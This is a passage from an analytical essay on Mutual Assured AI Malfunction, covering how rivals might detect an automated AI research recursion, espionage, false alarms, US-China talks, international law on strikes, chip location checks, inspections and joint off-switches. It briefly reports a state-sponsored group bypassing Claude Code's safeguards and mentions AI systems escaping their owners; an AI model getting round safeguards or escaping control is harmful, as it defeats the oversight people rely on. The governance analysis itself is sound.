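A recursion might not look like a large training run. Thousands of AI researchers reading, reasoning and writing code would use chips much as a chatbot does. Their experiments would involve many small training runs, and Kimpson and colleagues treat a few of these as normal in a data centre doing nothing suspicious. A meter might therefore detect only the occasional large run that produced a new model.

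Several of the most important facts about a project have no reliable outward sign. A better algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, and an unreleased model is a file. Only the company's internal records show how many AI systems are doing research and how much of it they do without help.

The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed on 5 December 2026 show that such hidden abilities can be strategically important. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber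 agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

Governments have spent decades and large sums trying to break each other's codes. In this case, two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography with models that no customer had tried. Counting the companies' cooling fans or testing their public models would not have revealed the discovery. There was a public hint on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. The example involves a single ability rather than a recursion, and the companies chose to disclose it. A company or government that wanted to use such a discovery against a rival would have good reason to keep it secret.

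### What spies could add

Since the important evidence is inside companies, a rival would depend heavily on spies and hackers, who have many ways to get in. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that Chinese and American companies often rent space in the same data centres, where an intruder could plant a listening device near a competitor's machines. The Gladstone researchers whom Perrigo interviewed thought that spies could observe closely guarded models as well as steal them, and that companies might be unable to secure dozens of new sites after building them.

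Secrets also become harder to keep as more people learn them. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on whether a company could hide a recursion, lists among the main objections that employees could leak the secret and that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway. A company might also need customers to help it improve its models, and it couldn't serve them its best model while keeping that model secret.

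But automation may weaken these objections. If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know about it, so a spy has fewer people to recruit. AI systems can also produce far more notes and code than a foreign agency could easily read, so a spy who copied a laboratory's files might still struggle to tell whether the next model was a modest improvement or a much larger one.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, point out that a sabotage standoff requires companies to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think that visibility is probably high now, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but they doubt that anyone can count on this to last. Companies that discover spies usually improve their security, so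 a rival that uses its access may lose it.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

In August 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that poor visibility could cause Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to fail in two ways. A state might miss a breakthrough until its rival was already dominant, or it might mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was racing to superintelligence.

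Arnold's first reason for expecting such mistakes is that chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to progress, because a new algorithm or model design can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American ones, partly because of better algorithms. Officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. DeepSeek published R1 openly, but the surprise suggests that American intelligence had given officials little warning of what the company could do with limited hardware.

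He also thinks that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and that the work is spread over too many places for them to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote. Chinese companies may be harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state, although many publish their models. Spying could also cause a crisis, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the agent intends. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

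Better intelligence reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, but with a given amount of evidence, a government can only reduce one by accepting more of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that one in fifty of the projects it watches is truly dangerous, and that its analysts flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. About 73% of their alarms will be false, because harmless projects are far more common. If the analysts demand stronger evidence, they might flag only 1% of harmless projects but 60% of dangerous ones. False alarms then fall to about 45% of all alarms, but the government misses two dangerous projects in five. Any danger that is rare and hard to recognise presents the same difficulty.

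Fear makes governments more likely to believe false alarms. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side suspects that the other is about to attack and therefore considers attacking first. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may have to assess large amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure, which makes a miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but reply, as they do to other warnings of instability, that any race to superintelligence has this problem. Abandoning the proposal would not solve it, but some strategies depend on good visibility more than others. Protecting its nuclear forces and power grid helps a country even if it knows little about its rival's laboratories, while sabotage is of little use unless it knows which project to attack and when. Arnold calls the proposal a necessary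 starting point, and wants governments to watch a wider range of signs, including algorithms, talent and energy, and to agree on clearer thresholds for action.

### Where a recursion would begin

The main proposed threshold is the start of an intelligence recursion. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, argues that great powers would be unlikely to recognise the critical point before superintelligence, and treats this as one of the most obvious differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Public evidence from late 2026 shows why that point would be hard to recognise.

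In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI had announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

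People still choose the tasks and do much of the work, so none of this is a recursion. But a rival that had set its red line at "half of AI research" would have trouble deciding whether OpenAI had reached it. The 46% is OpenAI's own estimate and covers tasks of one length, and longer tasks may matter more. A foreign government knows the figure only because OpenAI published it, and a company that feared sabotage could stop publishing.

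Within weeks, Google DeepMind gave two different impressions of how much AI was speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of AI capability had risen steadily. In an interview published on 29 November, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

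Both may be true, because AI can help a great deal with building its successors while the overall pace stays on trend, especially if each further gain is harder to find. Kavukcuoglu was also using "recursive self-improvement" in a looser sense than full autonomy. But an analyst in Beijing might relax after reading only the October report, or raise the alarm after reading only the interview.

The steady pace at Google DeepMind is also weak evidence that a recursion would be slow. Suppose that AI systems do a share *a* of the research in almost no time, while people and experiments do the rest at the old speed. Research then goes faster by a factor of

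1 / (1 − *a*)

Automating half the work only doubles the pace, while automating 90% raises it tenfold and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. An observer who tracked the share of automated work might see a smooth rise for years, even though most of the acceleration would come from the last few per cent. But if experiments make up a tenth of the work and can't be hurried, the pace can't rise more than tenfold.

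### How much warning a recursion would give

Hendrycks and Khoja don't list the projections behind their figure of months to years. They say that David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, thinks a recursion could take days to weeks. MIRI's published critique mentions only the possibility that a recursion would go "too quickly" for rivals to identify it and respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described an even faster takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days.

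Suppose a rival needs six weeks to detect a recursion, three weeks to decide what to do and two weeks to carry out an attack, a total of eleven weeks. A government that already had hackers in place and a settled policy might take one week, three days and one day for the same steps, a total of eleven days. Both sets of figures are guesses. The table shows how much time would remain before superintelligence when the attack took effect.

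| Length of the recursion | Response takes eleven weeks | Response takes eleven days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 41 weeks left | 50 weeks left |
| Six months | 15 weeks left | 24 weeks left |
| Three months | 2 weeks left | 11 weeks left |
| Three weeks | 8 weeks too late | 10 days left |
| Three days | More than 10 weeks too late | 8 days too late |

If a recursion takes a year, even a slow government has time to confirm its suspicions, issue a warning and try a mild attack before a severe one. If it takes three months, that government has to get nearly everything right the first time. If it takes three weeks, only a government that had already prepared an attack could act, and it would have three days to decide whether to risk a war. If the recursion takes three days, even a prepared government could not respond in time.

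Delay harms the rival even if the recursion is slow. If recursion makes progress ten times as fast, the leader gains about two years of ordinary progress in eleven weeks. By then the leader might have much better cyber defences, and the rival's plans, based on the old defences, might fail. With the eleven-day response, the leader would gain less than four months of ordinary progress.

The detection time is the least certain of these figures, because it is measured from the start of the recursion, and there may be no clear event to mark that start. If detection took twelve weeks instead of six, the slow government would be four weeks too late to stop a three-month recursion. Six weeks may be optimistic, since 17 months after Iran declared its newest enrichment plant, inspectors still could not say exactly where it was.

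A rival that expects a fast recursion therefore has two unattractive choices. It can prepare to respond faster by breaking into the leader's networks beforehand and letting officials, or even software, launch an attack without long discussion. That would leave little time to catch a false alarm, and the leader might discover the intrusion and assume an attack had begun. Or the rival can act before the recursion starts, in response to visible signs such as a new data centre, a large purchase of chips or a company's announced goal of building an automated researcher. Those signs may appear years in advance, but companies that only want to serve more customers also build data centres and buy chips.

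## What governments and their advisers have said and done

New data centres and large chip purchases have been visible for years, so governments have had time to react. If they behaved as MAIM predicts, they would be warning one another off dangerous projects and preparing to disable them. American officials talk openly about winning the AI race, but people outside government have spoken more explicitly about attacking a rival's data centres.

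### Official statements and the limits of silence

Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China is trailing substantially and that the United States wants to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ryan Hass of Brookings says the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race to explain why it wants to produce more energy and regulate AI companies less. These policies would speed up American AI rather than stop Chinese AI.

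In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to use AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Disruption could in principle include sabotaging a Chinese training run, but the pledge doesn't specify a target, and American hackers would have many other uses for such agents. Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Those hackers were using American AI as a tool, so they have some reason not to sabotage it.

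China may also care less about AGI than the MAIM debate assumes. Kyle Chan told a House committee at the April 2026 hearing *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge* (Chan, 2026) that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government services, not to achieve AGI. Jacob Stokes, writing for CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. A government with these priorities would have less reason to sabotage an American AGI project. But China could still fear American AGI without trying to build its own, and its view of American AI could change faster than its industrial plans.

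The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin writes in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (Hu, 2026), a piece about attacks on data centres, that Chinese and American officials do not discuss extreme military scenarios with each other in public. He presents this as an observation, not as the result of searching official documents.

Even if he is right, public silence would be weak evidence about secret plans. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a government has a covert programme to sabotage rival AI projects at 50%, and thinks a government with such a programme would admit it one time in twenty. Silence then lowers the estimate only to about 49%. Silence is stronger evidence about deterrence, because a threat can't deter a leader who never hears it. If a government with a deterrence policy would announce it seven times in ten, silence lowers the estimate that it has one from 50% to 23%. The seven in ten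 is an invented figure, kept below certainty because a government might warn its rivals privately, which outsiders would also miss.

### Stokes's call to plan for intervention

The report by Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, appeared on 27 August 2026. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices that Washington and Beijing would face in four phases:

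1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One is about to get it.
3. One has it and the other does not.
4. Both have it.

Stokes warns that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe the moment AGI emerges. This would matter most in the second phase, when a government considering a preventive attack would need to know that its rival was close to AGI.

According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that a lagging state could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating or hacking its sites, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins takes the lagging state to be the United States, but the same reasoning would apply to China if the United States got AGI first, which is the case most writers on MAIM have in mind.

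The United States leads China by some months, but Stokes thinks China could overtake it through a surprise breakthrough. If that happens, he wants Washington to consider extreme measures, including bombing the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China has AGI. He calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com.

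Press coverage partly conflated what Stokes wrote with what he said a week later. His executive summary recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" against Chinese development of AGI, and advises the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. It does not mention bombing, and the passages about strikes that journalists quote come from later in the report. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes added that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, the South China Morning Post reported the next day.

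Stokes thus asks the government to study an attack but does not recommend carrying one out. His view that AGI would not automatically bring dominance is also a reason for restraint, because a less likely danger justifies a less drastic response. Planning can still be worthwhile if it shows officials in advance that a strike would be a mistake. But it could also make a strike easier to order, because a government in a crisis tends to use the plans it already has.

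People in Washington were discussing attacks on AI projects before Stokes wrote. A December commentary from CNAS (2025) described opinions on AGI as ranging from support for a Manhattan Project to build it, to support for "military preemption" to stop anyone from building it. The commentary recommended humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

### Hartung's warning and Hu's threat

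William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a nonprofit in Washington, replied that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He also thought it would be extremely reckless to attack a data centre over its possible future use. This second objection would apply even if the risk of war were small, because the attacker would still be destroying a civilian building based on a forecast.

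Hu, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, went much further and argued that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He wanted China to begin by retaliating against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. If the United States hit the Chinese mainland, in his view, China should also fire intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads at targets in the United States. He estimated that each missile would cost a few hundred million yuan, which he thought China could easily afford. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

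Hu presents all this as a way to prevent a war. He thinks Washington might attack if gentler methods failed to hold China back, it believed it could destroy the data centres, and it expected China not to respond in kind. China can influence that last expectation by threatening to retaliate. This is deterrence by punishment, directed at the saboteur instead of the AI developer. In the worked model, the threat raises *E*, the harm a rival expects to suffer if it strikes, and makes the upper rungs of the escalation ladder less credible.

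Hu is writing about military strikes, and the threat would do much less to prevent covert sabotage because a victim might not know whom to punish for a failed training run. Together, Stokes and Hu suggest a standoff in which cyberattacks are tempting and bombing is very dangerous. The danger would arise if a cyberattack failed and the attacker had to choose between giving up and bombing.

Hu's response would also be hard to control. American commanders could not tell from a missile's flight whether it carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and they would have perhaps half an hour to decide. His plan to attack overseas data centres would bring other countries into the war. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to hurt a rival may increasingly target data centres, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf had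 already shown.

Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government. Stokes left office years ago, and Hu says he is retired and writes as a private citizen. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a hostile article on the Chinese-language Canadian news site 华侨网, concedes that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. Hu is less reassured, because American officials often move between think tanks and government, and Stokes might return to office. American readers could have a similar worry about Hu, since Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group.

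Stokes recommended an exercise at the end of August. By 4 September, Hu was asking for more nuclear weapons and telling Chinese readers that an influential American think tank was openly promoting strikes. A suggestion that a government should think about the subject was enough to cause alarm. The proposal for clearer escalation ladders assumes that governments can go further and tell one another what they would do without causing alarm.

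Faulty intelligence could produce a crisis even if neither side wanted one. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The analyst's report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The paper's title overstates the incident, because boarding the ship would not necessarily have led to war. But evidence of a secret AI breakthrough would be much harder to check than a ship's cargo.

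### Export controls as pressure short of force

The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI by restricting trade. In October 2022 it limited sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of these controls is advanced AI, which depends on enormous computing power. By its figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, and a comparable effort in 2030 could require millions. Smugglers might be able to supply 25,000 chips but would struggle to supply millions, so the controls should become more effective as training runs grow.

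Fear of AGI explains only part of this policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how members of the Biden administration became more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from building it first. But ChatGPT appeared almost eight weeks after the first controls, which also served ordinary military aims. Some officials had worried about advanced AI earlier, so the two motives are hard to separate.

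The controls support the claim that a great power will try to hold back a rival's AI, but they are more a means of staying ahead than a deterrent. The leading country imposes them, so they widen the gap that sabotage under MAIM is supposed to close. They also apply whether or not China makes a bid for dominance. A threat can deter only if the other side expects to be spared when it complies, and a Chinese promise not to attempt a recursion would not by itself restore the supply of chips.

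China has responded with economic pressure of its own. During its 2025 trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for many kinds of electronics and weapons. Iran likewise avoided open war after Stuxnet, which was also harmful but non-violent. American chip export controls may still make later sabotage more likely, because if China can't buy all the chips it wants, it may not expect to catch up and would then have more reason to stop the American project by other means.

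### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the United States and China to control AI as they control some weapons, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026). But Trump and Xi had talked about AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. The governments planned their first formal dialogue on AI safety for mid-September, with AI-enabled cyberattacks among the topics, according to a Reuters report cited by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026).

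After the two leaders met again in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help a government find out whether a cyberattack came from its rival or from an AI system that had escaped its owner. It would help less with deliberate sabotage, because a guilty government could deny responsibility. A government that suspected sabotage might also hesitate to describe the damage, because the saboteur would then learn how well the attack had worked.

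Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, as Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

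If both sides kept to the agreement, neither would respond to a fast recursion by taking the dangerous step of letting software launch an attack without waiting for officials. But the promise is unwritten, so there is little for either side to check. Both sides could also keep humans in control of military decisions and still race to superintelligence, or decide to sabotage a rival's project.

The talks give both advocates and critics of MAIM some evidence for their views. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss which projects alarm them, and a regular dialogue lets them do so. Critics can point out that the two governments started talking without a declared threat of sabotage, apparently because they share some fears. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that high-level talks should include AI safety for this reason,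 since instability caused by AI in one country can quickly spread to others.

### Coercion or self-defence

Governments that agree superintelligence is dangerous could still disagree about who is entitled to prevent it. The RAND critics of MAIM call its threats coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence, arguing that a state that disables a rival's project would be protecting its own survival.

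Both descriptions can be accurate, because a threat can protect one state by forcing another to give something up. Sabotaging the project acts against the source of the danger, whereas threatening ports or power stations uses harm to other things as leverage, which is ordinary coercion. MAIM's escalation ladder moves from the first to the second, so the claim of self-defence weakens towards the top.

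A government that uses sabotage to halt a rival's bid for superintelligence can plausibly claim to want only safety if it offers to accept the same limits. If it continues its own project, the sabotage also helps it compete. The rival would then have little reason to believe that the sabotage was defensive, and might retaliate as it would against any other attack.

### What the UN Charter implies for a strike

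The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. International law also does not generally limit how powerful a state may become. The International Court of Justice held in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments.

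Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also use force in self-defence shortly before an attack. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because rebels in Canada were using it. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A government that had spent weeks studying a rival's data centre would find this test very hard to meet.

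Supporters of a strike could answer that superintelligence makes the traditional test unworkable. If the leader would soon be able to block any defence, its rivals' last chance to protect themselves would come long before an attack. Some lawyers think a last chance should count. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments judging whether a threat is imminent should consider whether they will have another opportunity to act. But he was writing about armed groups that were planning attacks, and an AI company may not be planning one. A rival would have to infer hostile intent from a capability that does not exist yet.

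Self-defence is even harder to invoke against the danger that the leader will lose control of its AI, because no state would be planning an attack. A government could plead necessity, which sometimes excuses an otherwise unlawful act when it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, but lawyers generally do not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression.

Less escalatory actions are much easier to justify legally. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to the law of cyber operations by a group of international experts, the legal treatment of a cyberattack depends largely on whether its effects resemble those of ordinary force.

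| Action against an AI project | Probable position under international law |
|---|---|
| Export controls | Generally lawful, though trade agreements may limit them |
| Spying | No general prohibition, but usually a crime in the target country |
| Spoiling a training run without physical damage | Probably not a use of force, but possibly a violation of sovereignty |
| A cyberattack that destroys equipment or kills people | Probably a use of force |
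| A missile strike | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack |

The last row supports Hu's position more than the attacker's. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre without a valid claim of self-defence, China would have the right to defend itself, but its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Destroying data centres across the Pacific in revenge might not meet that standard. Even in a war begun lawfully, an attacker could target a data centre only if it contributed to military action and its destruction offered a definite military advantage. The attacker would also have to weigh the harm to hospitals and other civilian users.

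The Charter's ban on threats creates a further problem for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat of force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government might therefore break the law just by announcing that it would bomb any data centre running a recursion. Vague warnings and preparations for cyber sabotage would be easier to defend legally. This gives governments another reason for secrecy, but deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat.

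Legal rules alone would not stop a frightened great power. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in 1981 but imposed no sanctions. The United States and China can each veto any binding measure, so the Council could not authorise one to attack the other or punish it for doing so. The attacker would instead have to persuade other governments of the danger, including the allies whose bases, chips and intelligence it needed, and those governments might have no way of seeing the danger for themselves.

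## Proposals to make the standoff more stable

If outsiders could check what an AI project was doing, governments would attack fewer harmless projects and could show their allies better evidence against dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want inspections and joint off-switches to supplement spying. Critics of their proposal have suggested alternatives. MIRI would draw red lines much earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium would replace threats of sabotage with promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy would make the United States better able to withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough.

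| Design | What it forbids | How others would check | Response to a violation | Main weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM with inspections | A one-sided bid for superintelligence, above all a recursion | Spying at first, then inspections and chip monitoring | Escalating sabotage or a joint off-switch | Mistakes caused by poor intelligence |
| Earlier red lines | Advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing | Satellites, factory records and chip sales | Sabotage long before the project is dangerous | A late red line that rivals can hardly see |
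| Resilient Equilibrium | Attacks on AI projects | Mainly intelligence | Retaliation | The pressure to strike first |
| AGI Rideout | Nothing | There is no agreement to check | Withstanding attacks and countering new weapons | The rewards for striking or winning first |

### Checking where chips are

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and has to go both ways, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the reply takes. If a chip sold to a company in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is within 750 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The check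 fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another computer in Singapore.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the software version of this check as feasible in the near term. It cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain secure hardware that could sign the replies, but versions that strongly resist tampering still need research.

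In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think such checks could start within about a year and would be highly effective, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. They would combine the checks with video and on-site inspections, because the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

People can fool inspectors too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the men used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial numbers in place of equipment they had already shipped, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

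Congress may soon require some kind of check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The version a House committee passed in March would also accept periodic inspections. Laiba Rehman objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspections must be random or made at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move chips before the inspectors arrived.

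In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the act, to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but the defence bill was not yet law.

The act would help Washington track American chips abroad. A mutual standoff would also require China to be able to check chips in Indiana and the United States to be able to check Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia. Even then, each side would know where the other's chips were but not what they were computing.

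### Inspecting a project without learning its secrets

To learn what chips are computing, inspectors need to confirm that an owner's declared work follows the rules and that the owner isn't hiding other large-scale work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes ways to do this without exposing the models.

The owner could first record its models, data and code in an encrypted form that it can't secretly alter later. Devices that both governments had examined would record the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use. A small cluster of computers, guarded by both governments, would then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. If the results match, and the declared work accounts for all the computing the site did, the declaration is probably honest. The cluster could also test the declared models for forbidden abilities and show the inspectors only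 whether the models passed.

The cluster wouldn't have to repeat much. If 1% of the pieces contained forbidden work and repeating a piece always exposed it, repeating 300 random pieces would catch the owner about 95% of the time.

When *Verifying International Agreements on AI* appeared in July 2025, many of the devices needed to verify an AI agreement did not exist, and a determined government could probably have evaded the rest. Interviews and whistleblower programmes would be ready sooner, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects low-tech methods to be critical if states need to verify an agreement soon. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors come across fewer secrets.

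These methods are better at detecting a large training run than a recursion, which would mostly involve running existing models. Because that takes relatively few chips, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that inspectors could confidently rule out forbidden research only by monitoring nearly every relevant cluster.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that governments would accept such intrusive checks. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones without seeing secrets. A nuclear inspector who visits a power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces, but an AI inspector might learn the country's algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. They therefore consider an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency fundamentally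 flawed.

Inspections that reported only a pass or a fail would address much of this objection if they worked. But each government would also have to believe that the devices in its data centres were not sending secrets to the other side.

### Joint off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches without explaining them. One possible design uses chips that run only while they hold a valid permit, which expires every few weeks. If both governments have to renew the permit, either can stop the chips by refusing. If one government's renewal is enough, the chips stop only when both refuse.

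A switch that let either government stop the other's chips would keep both vulnerable, as MAIM requires, without missiles. It would also leave the chips undamaged, so a mistake might set work back by days instead of years. But because the switch would be easy to use and kill no one, governments would be tempted to use it on weaker evidence, or as leverage in a dispute over Taiwan. If each government had a 2% chance a year of wrongly stopping the other's chips, the chance of at least one wrongful stoppage in ten years would be about one in three.

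Requiring both governments to agree would prevent such abuse, but the government that broke the rules could then block the response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A third country could hold the deciding vote, although the United States and China would then have to trust it with one of their most valuable industries.

Today's location checks can't serve as off-switches because they only report where a chip is. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes a system that uses 5G signals and a special chip to act against hardware in the wrong place. Such a system would attract hackers, who could use it to shut down a country's AI. The country housing the chips could also try to remove the switch. If the attempt took weeks and the other side noticed, the switch would at least have given warning.

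### Whether threats can win inspections

Even a badly informed rival can use the threat of sabotage to persuade the owner of a harmless project to accept inspections. MIRI's objection that the plan is circular, because the threats depend on the inspections they are meant to secure, is therefore not decisive. Suppose the owner sees a 5% chance that a rival will mistake the project for a recursion and do $10 billion of damage. If an inspection would remove that danger, the owner should accept it as long as the secrets it might expose are worth less than $500 million.

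A rival could then treat a refusal as evidence that a project is dangerous. Suppose one project in fifty is dangerous, and the owners of dangerous projects always refuse inspection. If a tenth of the harmless projects also refuse, a refusal raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 2% to about 17%. If half of the harmless projects refuse, it raises the chance only to about 4%. Inspections must therefore protect commercial secrets well enough that nearly every innocent owner accepts them. Even a 17% chance might justify closer spying, but it would hardly justify a missile strike.

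This avoids the circularity, but it relies on fear of mistaken attacks, which inspections are supposed to prevent. When the rival's intelligence is worse, innocent owners have more reason to admit inspectors, but the rival is also more likely to attack one of them before they do. A country may also shut inspectors out after an attack, as Iran did.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence can provide one. Rewards could also start the process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the United States could relax its broad chip bans if it could check how buyers used the chips. China would then gain computing power by accepting monitoring, without any threat of sabotage. Avellar and Grunewald add that governments could test verification methods on exports before relying on them for a wider agreement.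 Chinese access to American laboratories would require a separate bargain. MIRI wants more research on combining threats with inducements, and it objects most strongly to plans that rely on threats alone.

### Red lines at chip factories and large data centres

MIRI instead proposes preventing advanced AI development before any laboratory can start a recursion. Governments would set red lines at advanced chip production or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can observe chip production and data centres much more easily than who is doing a laboratory's research, and a large site takes many months to build.

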